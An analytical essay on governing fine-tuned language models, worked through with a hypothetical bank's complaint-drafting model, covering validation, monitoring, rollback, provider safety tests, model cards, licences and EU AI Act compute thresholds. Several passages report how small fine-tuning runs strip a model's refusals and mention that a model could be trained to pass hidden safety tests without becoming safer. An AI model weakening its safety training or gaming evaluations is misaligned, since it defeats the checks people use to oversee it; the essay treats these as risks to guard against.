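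The committee must also be able to refuse. The Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators call for "effective challenge" in their joint *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). This means critical review by experts who know enough to find problems, are independent enough to be objective, and have the standing to get changes made. The guidance excludes generative AI, including the bank's model, because the technology is new and changing quickly. But the regulators still expect banks to work out suitable controls for the tools it leaves out, and effective challenge seems as useful for this model as it is for a credit model.

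According to the same guidance, validation normally comes before first use, but an urgent need may justify an exception if the bank limits the model's use or monitors it more closely. Our bank could face this choice if a card system failure led to 5,000 complaints in a week. The committee might restrict the model to complaints about the failure, waive one test for 30 days, and record both limits in the audit trail. Without an expiry date, the waiver could easily stay in force after the emergency ended.

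An approval should cover one version of the model, with one system prompt, for one use. If the marketing team later wants the same model to write to new customers, the bank should assess the risks again, as NIST recommends for any move into a new domain. The complaints tests were based on the assumption that an employee who knew the case would read every draft.

### Monitoring and rollback

The model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, but the letters it receives change. Afdideh and colleagues distinguish two kinds of drift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answers do not, as when the bank launches an app and begins to receive complaints about it. In concept drift, the right answer to the same letter changes, perhaps because a new rule entitles customers to refunds that the bank used to refuse.

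Software can often detect covariate shift from the letters alone. Correcting concept drift usually takes newly labelled examples and costs more. Concept drift is a particular problem for a fine-tuned model, which may have learned the old rule from thousands of replies. The bank will normally know about a new rule in advance, so it can require a review of the model whenever the refund policy changes.

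The easiest thing to monitor is how much staff change each draft before sending it. Fewer corrections could mean that the drafts have improved, or that staff have stopped reading them carefully. Ojewale and colleagues describe a similar problem in an imaginary hospital, where an assistant drafts visit notes and doctors are late to follow up abnormal test results. To learn whether the assistant contributed to the delays, the hospital needs to know how often doctors accepted its drafts with few edits. Our bank could have a second employee grade 50 randomly chosen letters a month, which would help show whether the drafts have improved or staff are checking them carelessly.

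NIST recommends agreeing in advance on what would justify switching a system off. For the bank, this might be one letter that reveals another customer's details or three wrongly denied refunds in a monthly sample. The duty manager should be able to act on these rules without waiting for the committee. Ojewale and colleagues recommend that the audit trail record who has this authority.

If the bank uses a separate adapter, an engineer can replace it with the previous one in minutes. The engineer must also restore the system prompt and document store that went with the earlier version, or the bank will be running a combination that nobody has tested. An earlier adapter may have the same fault if it was trained on the same files. The bank should therefore keep enough trained staff to write letters by hand for a while, which NIST accepts as a possible fallback.

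Rollback does not help customers who have already received a bad letter. The bank can find them only if it stored the model's version number with every letter it sent.

### Re-tuning and changes approved in advance

The bank may want to add new complaint files and re-tune the model every quarter. Repeating the full approval each time would be slow, but approving all future versions at once would make the approval meaningless. Medical regulators have faced the same problem. According to *AEGIS*, manufacturers generally lock the AI models in medical devices once regulators have authorised them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or authorised over 1,500 devices with AI models by June 2026.

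The FDA began looking for an alternative in 2019. Its August 2025 guidance describes the result, the predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer submits along with the device. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* explains that the plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their likely effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new marketing submission. The plan does not allow a device to keep learning by itself, take on a new purpose or switch freely to a different model.

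Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, was updated in this way. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports that the new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity, the shares of sick and healthy patients that it classifies correctly. The developers tested it only on patients whose data they had not used for retraining. They also checked that it was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients. Such comparisons usually allow a small loss in performance, so repeated updates could gradually make a device worse for one group even if it still met its overall targets.

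These plans are still fairly uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had a plan. More than half of the 28 were in radiology.

Outsiders can also find it hard to judge a plan. The FDA recommends publishing a summary of the planned changes, the test methods, the required performance and how the manufacturer will inform users, according to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*. But Afdideh and colleagues cite audits which found that past and current submissions persistently leave out technical details readers need to judge how reliable a model is and how it has changed. Among the 168 devices from 2024, only 77 (45.8%) had public summaries that gave any information about patients' sex, race or ethnicity. A doctor who reads one of the other summaries can't tell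 whether the manufacturer tested the device on patients like hers, before or after an update.

A plan for the bank could allow new complaint files as long as engineers keep the same base model, adapter size and purpose. It would set the tests and limits in advance, and the results would go to the complaints staff as well as the committee. Even with an approved procedure, the bank still has to test each version, since Choi and colleagues found that a procedure that usually works can still produce a bad model. Each version also has to stay within a fixed margin of the one the committee first approved. If the bank compared each version only with the previous one and allowed 1 percentage point more harmful answers each time, eight quarterly updates could add 8 points without failing a test.

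A new base model should fall outside the plan. An adapter corrects one particular set of weights. If the developer replaces $W_0$ with $W_0'$, nobody has trained or tested $W_0' + BA$, and the engineer can't even add $BA$ to $W_0'$ if their shapes differ. The bank has to train a new adapter and compare the result with the new base model, to see what tuning changed, and with the version in use, to see what will change for staff and customers.

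Financial regulators are moving in a similar direction. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that cover AI risks across the life cycle at all financial institutions. The earlier draft, which Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed Rules Show MAS Is Ready to End Unchecked AI Growth* describes, required institutions to decide for themselves when fine-tuning or retraining was significant enough to need new validation. Institutions could make that decision in a written change plan, before they are under time pressure.

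A bank in Singapore would still have these duties if it bought a tuned model. Institutions remain accountable for AI that other companies develop or run for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives October 2027 as the start of the oversight requirements and October 2028 for the life-cycle controls.

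### Deletion and retirement

When a customer asks the bank to delete her data, staff can remove her letter from the complaints system and the training set, then use the file list to find every version of the model that was trained on it. Retraining after each request would require a new round of tests, so the bank could instead leave her letter out of the next quarterly run and withdraw the old version when the new one is ready. The law and the contents of the letter determine whether she has to accept a wait of up to three months. If tests show that the model can reproduce her account number, the bank should withdraw that version at once.

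The audit trail makes deletion harder, because removing an entry breaks the chain of hashes. The bank should keep the letters out of the trail. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging hashes and redacted summaries, with pointers to fuller records that fewer people can open. The bank can then delete the full record without breaking the chain.

To retire a model, engineers have to find every copy of it: the adapter, any version merged with the base model, the training checkpoints, and the backups. NIST recommends considering how long the organisation must keep the data, how data might leak after the system is retired, and which other systems depend on it.

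The bank also has a reason to keep the weights. A customer may challenge a letter two years after receiving it, and the bank can rerun her complaint through the same model only if it has kept a copy. But that copy may contain other customers' details. A reasonable compromise is to keep one copy offline, accessible to very few people, until the time limit for such challenges has passed. The bank can keep the test results and approvals longer if they contain no customer data.

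Other systems that depend on the model are the easiest thing to overlook. If another team has trained a chatbot on the model's drafts, the chatbot may retain some of the model's errors, and perhaps some customers' details, after the bank has deleted the model. The bank would discover this only if the chatbot's file list included the drafts as a source.

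## Hosted services and open weights: who can control what

Many of the bank's controls depend on who has the model's weights. Somebody has to hash them, keep a copy in case a customer challenges an old letter, and delete them when the bank stops using the model. A bank that tunes a hosted model leaves much of this to the provider, but it may get a safety test from people outside its own project.

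The table compares three arrangements, because some providers also tune open-weight models on their customers' behalf.

| | Hosted closed model | Open-weight model, tuned by a provider | Open-weight model on the bank's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the training data | Bank and provider | Bank and provider | Bank |
| Who holds the base weights | Provider | Anyone who downloads them | Anyone who downloads them |
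| Who holds the tuned weights | Provider | Provider, and the bank if the service allows downloads | Bank |
| Who holds the usage logs | Provider and bank | Provider and bank | Bank |
| Who can screen the training job | Provider and bank | Provider and bank | Bank |
| Who can test the result | Provider, and the bank through the model's answers | The same, unless the bank can download the weights | Bank |
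| Who can withdraw the tuned model | Provider or bank | Provider or bank | Bank, until it shares a copy |

The company that hosts a model is not always its developer. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models on its own computers and promises customers that OpenAI can't access their training data, prompts or outputs. This protects confidentiality, but it also means that only Microsoft and the customer can check how fine-tuning affected the safety training that OpenAI did.

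### A hosted job from upload to deployment

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* and Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describe most of what happens to a hosted fine-tuning job. Microsoft's guide covers GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so some details may have changed.

The bank would start by uploading its letters and replies. OpenAI accepts as few as 10 examples and recommends starting with 50, so a customer can produce a new version of a model with very little work. Microsoft's service stores the file in encrypted form in the customer's own storage area, and the customer can delete it at any time.

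Before training, Microsoft's software scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate or unfairness, and self-harm. If any of these exceeds a set severity, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories it found and doesn't charge for the job. The scan should catch openly harmful text, but it has little chance of catching a polite letter that denies a valid refund, or the ordinary helpful answers that weakened refusals in the experiments by Qi and colleagues. More thorough screening helps only partly. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) reports that an AI auditor caught 56.2% of deliberately harmful jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It also reports that accidental damage from harmless data was still hard to detect.

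A scan can also reject data that the customer needs. In a Microsoft forum post, *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) described a job that failed because the scan had flagged examples for violence. Her organisation was building a classifier that had to learn from those examples. The organisation already had permission to change the content filters on its deployed models, but Microsoft sets the thresholds for the training check separately and customers can't change them. Our bank could have the same problem, since people in serious debt sometimes write about suicide. Those letters need the most careful replies, but if the bank removed them to pass the scan, the model wouldn't be trained on them.

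After training, both companies test the model before the customer can deploy it. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and looks for the same four kinds of harm. OpenAI tests 13 categories, including instructions for illegal acts, propaganda, sensitive data and advice that breaks its policies. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category failed. These tests can detect that a model now refuses fewer harmful requests, even when no scan of the training data would reveal it. A bank that tunes a model on its own machines has to build its own tests.

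Passing such a test doesn't show that the model is as safe as before. If a provider blocks any model that answers more than 5% of the harmful prompts in its test, a model that went from 1% to 4% would pass, although fine-tuning had quadrupled the rate. Microsoft's four categories also leave out fraud and malware, two of the areas where Qi and colleagues found fine-tuning weakened safety most. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations as well, and the bank would still need the regression test described earlier.

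Google's documentation is less informative about safety. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an optional evaluation after training, in which the customer chooses the measures, and its sample code scores fluency. The guide mentions no compulsory safety test, though Google may still run one.

Once the model is in use, the provider can enforce its terms. Microsoft looks for signs of repeated abuse and may select a sample of the customer's prompts and the model's answers for review. Another AI model normally reviews the sample, with review by Microsoft employees as a further step. Microsoft can limit access for customers whose use looks seriously or repeatedly abusive. Some customers get approval to opt out of human review. Before deploying the model, the bank should decide whether to apply for this approval, because a flagged prompt could contain a bank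 customer's whole letter.

### What the customer cannot see

A customer on Microsoft's pay-per-use service can delete a tuned model but can't download it. The bank therefore can't probe the model's internal activity, as Cao and colleagues did, or measure how much its weights have changed, or hash them. Its audit trail would have to record the job number and the model's name, and the bank would have to trust Microsoft to keep serving the same version. Microsoft does commit to fixed weights for models in general release, and to security patches that don't affect their outputs.

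The provider's tests are also mostly hidden. The OpenAI and Microsoft guides give neither the test prompts nor the pass thresholds, and Microsoft logs only whether a model is "deployable or not deployable". The bank would not learn whether its model had passed easily or only just, and it would have no score to compare with next quarter's. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a customer who knew the prompts could train a model to pass the test without making it safer.

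Safety test results can change even when the customer's data has not. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer describes tuning GPT-4.1 mini on a dataset that had passed OpenAI's tests before, with the same seed and settings, and the new model failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had made an update to prevent this from recurring. In another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer complains that OpenAI rejected clean training files as unsafe without explaining why.

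Nobody outside OpenAI can check what these customers reported, and a few complaints can't show how common the problem is. The results could also vary because training runs differ by chance, so a model close to a threshold might pass in March and fail the same tests in June. A bank that re-tunes every quarter should keep the previous version running until the new one has passed.

A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) argued that closed models that customers can fine-tune are much closer to open models in risk than policymakers assumed. The brief is right about what fine-tuning can do to a model, since that doesn't depend on whose computer does the training. The two differ after training, because the host of a closed model can test the result, monitor how customers use it and switch it off.

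### OpenAI's withdrawal of self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never run one. From 2 July, it also excluded any organisation that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027. Tuned models will remain available until OpenAI retires their base models.

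The page gives no reasons for the closure. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting had become cheaper and faster, and that "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". Tessl, which published the article, sells tools for the prompting and testing that would replace fine-tuning, so it had an interest in this explanation.

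The explanation is plausible for tasks such as keeping to a house style, but some customers still want to tune. In February 2026, Microsoft extended training on GPT-4o for its existing customers. Its announcement, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026), mentions "hundreds of customers" with tuned versions. That is a small number for a service that already had more than 18,000 client organisations in 2023. It may be that few organisations fine-tune but those that do rely on it.

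The first tuned models have already reached their end date. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. It recommends replacing a tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo with an untuned GPT-5.4 mini. For our bank, this would be a new base model that needs a full new approval. According to Sawers, OpenAI is not adding models to its tuning platform, so the bank couldn't tune the replacement there.

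In a forum thread about the closure, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer asks whether the money spent on tuning GPT-4.1 mini will be wasted once OpenAI retires the model. The money won't be entirely wasted, because the customer can reuse the training data and test prompts with another model. Test records are easier to lose. OpenAI's tuning guide tells customers to set up evaluations before training, but OpenAI scheduled its evaluation platform to shut down on 30 November 2026. A bank that kept its results only there would have had to copy them elsewhere before that date.

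Retirement also makes old decisions harder to investigate. Microsoft plans to switch off tuned GPT-4.1 models on 14 October 2027 and doesn't extend its retirement dates. It can also retire a model at short notice if it finds a security or compliance problem. If the bank tuned GPT-4.1 in January 2027, it could use the result for about nine months. If a customer challenged a letter two years later, the bank couldn't rerun her complaint through the tuned model. On the hosted route, the bank should therefore store each draft with the exact prompt and retrieved documents that produced it.

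### Where hosted fine-tuning is still available

Google, Microsoft and Amazon all still offer fine-tuning. Google Cloud supports supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences and reinforcement fine-tuning for its Gemini models, and its sample code tunes Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers models such as Llama 3.1. Microsoft has added four open-weight models to its service. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's Nova models and models from Anthropic and Meta. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists three models.

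| Service | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, for existing customers until 6 January 2027 | None listed |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, for existing customers until at least April 2027 | Qwen3 32B, Ministral 3B, gpt-oss-20B, Llama 3.3 70B |
| Google Cloud | Gemini models, including 3.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 and others |
| Amazon | Nova models, including Nova 2 Lite; Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3.1; gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B (reinforcement only) |

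New customers have less choice than the table suggests. Microsoft's April 2027 end date for training applies only to existing customers. For everyone else, training ends when the base model retires, normally 18 months after launch, which for GPT-4.1 would have been October 2026. If Microsoft kept to that schedule, a bank that first approached it in December 2026 would have to choose another model.

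Many of the closed models in the table are also fairly old. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024. A bank that wants to tune one of them should first check whether a newer model could do the task just as well with a good prompt.

Some of OpenAI's former fine-tuning customers will go back to prompting. Others will download an open-weight model and tune it themselves, and OpenAI will no longer run its 13 tests on their models. Nobody has published figures on how many choose each option, so it is unclear whether the closure will make tuned models safer or less safe overall.

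A provider-run service for open-weight models is a reasonable compromise for a bank without its own AI engineers. If the service closes, the bank can take its files and the same public base model to another company and train again. The new version would need new tests, but the bank would already be familiar with the base model.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

When a developer releases weights, each person who downloads them gets a complete working copy. The copy runs without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot stop its use by suspending an account or turning off a server. If the developer removes the download page, existing copies still work, and anyone who has one can upload it elsewhere.

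If the developer of an open-weight model discovers a flaw in its safety training, it can publish a better version, but it can't make anyone switch. Hosting sites can search for copies of the withdrawn file by its hash, but a single training step changes the weights and therefore the hash, so this search would miss every merged or fully fine-tuned version.

This permanence helps our bank, because no supplier can retire the model in the middle of an investigation. The complaint letters also never have to leave the bank's own computers. But nobody outside the bank will stop a bad version from going live.

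Some companies can still limit misuse of open-weight models. Srikumar and colleagues, who held a workshop on the subject in April 2024, point out that a site that runs models for its users can monitor that use much as an application developer can. In their example of fake intimate images, model developers can filter their training data, hosting sites can remove models tailored to produce such images, and social networks can limit the spread of the images. But each company can assume that another will act, and someone who runs a model privately avoids most of these companies.

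### What model cards contain

Developers can't directly control a model once someone has downloaded it, so they rely on documents. A model card describes the model and its limits, an acceptable use policy lists forbidden uses, and a licence gives legal permission to use, change and share the weights. The licence should also make the acceptable use policy binding.

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) checked how often this happens among the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026.

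| What the model had | Number of models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| A permissive licence | 307 | 61.4% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The figure for safety information is probably too high. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for keywords, and their list for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers includes any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that mentioned "multilingual capabilities" would count as a match. They found 256 models with a match in this category, and it seems unlikely that so many cards discuss weapons. A keyword search also can't distinguish a test result from a disclaimer. Chae and colleagues report that many safety sections include a warning that the model "may generate harmful content" but don't describe what anyone tested or how the model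 failed.

The share of models with a use policy depends on what counts as having one. Alibaba has published a policy for its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample, but their cards and licences don't mention it. Chae and colleagues left it out, and including it would nearly double the share, to 40.4%. Leaving it out seems right, since a developer who reads only the card and the licence wouldn't learn that the policy exists.

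Among these 500 models, the more popular ones were not better documented. Download numbers explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance terms a card contained. The developer's identity was a better predictor, with cards from Meta and Google tending to contain more of these terms. The thousands of lesser-known fine-tuned models outside the top 500 probably have less detailed cards, but Chae and colleagues did not examine them.

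### Why a use policy may not bind anyone

Most of the 307 permissive licences are standard software licences, and 223 of them are Apache 2.0. Chae and colleagues argue that a developer can't release a model under such a licence and also forbid certain uses. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use and modify the work, lists all the conditions for redistributing it, and doesn't require users to accept further terms. The Open Source Initiative does not approve licences that restrict fields of use. A separate policy that forbids high-risk uses, for example, conflicts with the licence, which already permits them.

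A second weakness of a separate policy is that, if it imposes duties, it generally needs the user's consent or at least fair notice. A licence can take effect without the user's agreement because it grants permission. US courts have been reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to, and Chae and colleagues cite a 2014 appeal court ruling involving the bookseller Barnes & Noble. A policy that the model card never mentions is even harder to enforce.

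Some developers avoid the conflict by writing their own licence. Meta's Llama licence includes the use policy, and breaking the policy can end the user's right to the model. But such licences may be legally weak, because they depend largely on copyright, which protects human authorship, and no court has settled whether it covers weights produced by training. A developer also has to find out about a violation before it can act, and the user still has a copy of the model after the licence ends.

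The argument is persuasive for Apache 2.0, although it comes from a position paper and courts in other countries may disagree. Our bank should not ignore a use policy just because it may not be enforceable. If the bank tunes a Llama model, it has to check the use policy, because the policy is part of the licence. If it tunes a Qwen model under Apache 2.0, the policy may have no legal force, but the bank can still learn from the restrictions which uses worried the developer.

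A fine-tuned model can also be subject to more than one licence. DeepSeek made its distilled models by training other companies' models on its own model's output. It releases them under the permissive MIT licence, but the terms of the original base models still apply. A bank that reads only the newest licence could miss conditions from an earlier one.

### Records of a model's ancestry

The bank needs to know where a model came from to find all the terms that apply and to judge the model's behaviour. Traits passed from teacher to student models most readily when the two shared a base model. Refusals can come from the original developer, a later fine-tuner or a third company's model that wrote the training examples.

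Model cards often omit whether another model generated the training data, graded the model's answers or served as a teacher. Chae and colleagues call this the "hidden heritage problem" and write that developers rarely report such information in any standard form. They don't give a count of the cards with this gap. Counting them would be hard, because a researcher reading a card can't tell when the developer has left out, for example, that another company's model wrote half the training data.

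The problem gets worse with each round of tuning. If each developer in a chain has a 90% chance of recording the previous model correctly, independently of the others, the chance of a complete record after four rounds is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. One missing entry also breaks the link to every earlier model, even if the earlier developers kept careful records.

Chae and colleagues suggest that hosting sites could pass these records on automatically when someone uploads a tuned version, and that developers could sign their model cards digitally. A signature would show who issued the card, but not that it was accurate. A site could at least compare a new model's weights with those of its stated base model, but this would not reveal which model generated the training data.

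### The proposed safety card

Chae and colleagues' main proposal is a standard safety card for open-weight models. It has fields for the base model and its exact version, any merging with other models, and any other model that influenced the training. Other fields cover how the developer did the safety training, whether people or AI systems supplied the feedback, and whether anyone checked the AI's judgements.

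In another part of the card, on observed behaviour, the developer would report how often the model refused direct requests, reworded requests and requests disguised as fiction, rather than give a general warning. The developer would also state the size of the test and name the grader. Other boxes cover tests of bias, medical and financial advice, and loss of safety compared with the base model. A separate notice tells fine-tuners that the results apply only to the release the developer tested, and that they must update or replace the card.

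The template would be a clear improvement on most current cards, and its warning to fine-tuners is right. I find its principle of "provenance over benchmarks" less convincing, since it strongly recommends a record of ancestry but makes numerical safety benchmarks optional. Ancestry is a poor substitute for testing a tuned model, because the same base model can keep refusing harmful requests or stop refusing them, depending on the tuning data.

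The template also lets a fine-tuner meet the minimum by spot-checking "key safety scenarios". Our bank could fill in the card honestly after such spot-checks and still know little about its model. The bank would do better to attach the full results of its regression test, with the number of prompts and the uncertainty.

Chae and colleagues accept that developers may report selectively and that some will produce impressive paperwork for models that are no safer, but they hope outside audits and checks by hosting sites will help. They would rather not depend on lawsuits, and suggest that sites make users acknowledge the safety information before downloading, feature well-documented models more prominently, and remove models that people repeatedly misuse. These measures could work for an organisation like our bank, which wants to follow the rules and mostly needs to be told what they are, but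 would do little to stop someone who already has a copy and intends to misuse it.

They also propose a revised Apache licence that includes a use policy and covers the model's outputs and data. This would remove the contradiction between the two documents, but only for models released under the new licence. The hundreds of popular models already available under permissive licences would keep their current terms.

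### Safeguards built in before release

A developer has the most control over an open-weight model before anyone downloads it. Srikumar and colleagues list steps the developer can take at that stage, including filtering harmful material out of the training data, testing for misuse, and building in safeguards meant to survive later modification.

Guo and colleagues found that ordinary safety training does not reliably survive fine-tuning, even when the developer adds thousands of extra refusals. The probe experiments suggest that a model that has learned to refuse still has the knowledge behind the refusal. Filtering that material out of the training data leaves the model with much less to reveal. A fine-tuner would then have to find the material and teach it to the model, which is harder than weakening a refusal by accident.

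Filtering suits specialised knowledge that few legitimate users need, but it can't remove the ability to write a convincing fraudulent letter, because writing a convincing genuine one takes the same ability. Filters can also remove useful material, and a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt or a document store. Srikumar and colleagues warn that technical safeguards in general are hard to build and hard to make last when other people can modify the model.

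Before releasing the weights, a developer should therefore test a safeguard by fine-tuning the model on harmless as well as harmful data. It should also report how much training the safeguard withstood, because "resistant to fine-tuning" means little if the developer tried only 100 examples and a customer uses 20,000.

Srikumar and colleagues also recommend releasing models in stages. A developer could first offer a model as a hosted service, let customers fine-tune it there, and see what goes wrong. If the safeguards failed under ordinary use, the developer could repair them or keep the weights private. Once it has published the weights, it can no longer repair or withdraw the copies that people have downloaded.

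## When the law treats a fine-tuner as the provider of a new model

The law has to settle when someone who changes a model's weights takes over the original developer's duties. Under the EU's AI Act, the main duties for a general-purpose AI model fall on its provider, the party that develops the model and places it on the market. The Act's preamble says that fine-tuning can turn a model into a new one, but the Act doesn't say how much fine-tuning this takes.

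The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* in July 2025. Under the guidelines, a downstream developer becomes a provider only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means large-scale harm of a kind specific to the most advanced models. The Commission's "indicative criterion" is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

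The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission bases its enforcement on them, and according to its *General FAQ*, it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

### The one-third threshold

Engineers usually estimate training compute as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of FLOP (single arithmetic operations), $N$ is the number of weights, and $D$ is the number of tokens the model trains on. For each token, each weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the software works out how to change the weights.

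Suppose a company fine-tunes a model with 8 billion weights on 10 million tokens:

$$C_{\text{tune}} \approx 6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{7} = 4.8 \times 10^{17}$$

If the developer pretrained the model on 15 trillion tokens, a third of the original compute is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{orig}} \approx \tfrac{1}{3} \times 6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 2.4 \times 10^{23}$$

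The threshold is 500,000 times the compute the company used. Our bank has 20 million tokens of complaint files and would have to train on them 250,000 times to reach it. With an adapter, the bank would need even more passes, since the software can skip about a third of the work when the original weights stay fixed.

The number of weights cancels out of this comparison, so for any model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is about 5 trillion tokens of full fine-tuning. The Commission chose a relative threshold for this reason. Training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so people who tune large models would have reached a fixed FLOP threshold with less data.

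Many developers don't publish their training compute. If a downstream developer can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. For models with systemic risk, that threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the Act presumes that a model has the most advanced capabilities. For other general-purpose models, it is 10²³ FLOP, above which the Commission normally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose.

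| Model | Threshold in FLOP | Tokens of full fine-tuning needed | Passes through the bank's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, known to have trained on 15 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10²³ | 5 trillion | 250,000 |
| 8 billion weights, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | about 690 billion | about 35,000 |
| 400 billion weights, systemic risk, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | about 1.4 trillion | about 70,000 |

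The substitute threshold is usually lower than the one based on the model's actual training compute, because training a general-purpose model normally takes more than 10²³ FLOP. For the 8-billion-weight model, it is about a seventh as high. A developer that keeps its compute secret therefore lowers the threshold for its own customers, though a bank's fine-tuning would still fall below it.

Hardly anyone who fine-tunes a model today will cross either threshold. Even the K2 Team's 250 billion tokens of demonstrations come to about 3% of the threshold for a model pretrained on 22 trillion tokens. The Commission concedes that few modifications may qualify for now and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking". Reinforcement learning is the most likely way to meet it. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that training after pretraining may have taken 40% of all the compute for OpenAI's o1 model.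 That would be two thirds of the compute used for pretraining, so a company that did as much training on someone else's model would be well over the threshold.

### Whose modification it is

The threshold applies only to anyone other than the model's original provider. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), anything the original provider does to its model after the main training run, including fine-tuning it for a special purpose, belongs to the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. The Commission's earlier consultation draft, which Hacker and Holweg analysed, also used the one-third figure to distinguish a developer's new models from new versions of its old ones.

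It therefore matters who modified the model, which isn't obvious on a hosted service because the bank chooses the files but the service runs the training and keeps the weights. The Commission says in a footnote that this needs a case-by-case assessment and that control over the weights may be an important factor. The CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office also mentioned operational control in a later set of answers. A bank therefore has a decent argument that the service provider modified the model if it tuned a hosted one, but not if it downloaded the weights.

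When someone else's changes to a model fall below the threshold, the original provider still seems to be responsible for compliance. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers this from the guidelines. There is an exception if the downstream developer puts the modified model on the market under its own name or trademark.

Hacker and Holweg take the point about names further. By analogy with the Act's rule for high-risk systems, they argue that a firm would become the provider of a general-purpose model if it gave the model to its staff under its own name, such as "PromptCompany-GPT", but not under a fantasy name such as "UnicornGPT". On their reading, a company's choice of name could make it a provider even if it had trained nothing, or let it escape a provider's duties even if it had accidentally destroyed a model's refusals. The Commission may not share this scholarly reading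 of the Act, but the bank loses nothing by choosing a neutral name.

The model rules exempt a company's own model when it is used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, and the model does not pose systemic risk. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, points out that each condition is open to interpretation. A back-office model can gradually become essential to a service that customers use. Our bank's drafts help decide whether customers get refunds, so the bank would be unwise to rely on this exemption, but the compute threshold still keeps it from becoming a provider.

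### What a new provider has to do

A downstream developer who does cross the threshold doesn't inherit all the paperwork for the original model. The Commission limits the duties to the modification:

- technical documentation of the changes, for the authorities on request and for companies that build the model into their systems
- a policy for complying with copyright law, covering the data used in the modification
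- a public summary of that data
- a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere.

A developer who releases the modified model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation or appoint a representative, unless the model poses systemic risk. The copyright policy and the data summary are still required.

The burden is much heavier if the original model had systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the modified model has it too. The new provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model and test it against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The Commission's reason is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the Commission expects the original provider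 to foresee the effects of smaller modifications.

### Small training runs with large effects

That expectation fits poorly with the experiments on refusals. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for five passes over 100 harmless examples removed most of its refusals. Even if each example were 1,000 tokens long, the run would have used 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a ten-millionth of the threshold for a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens.

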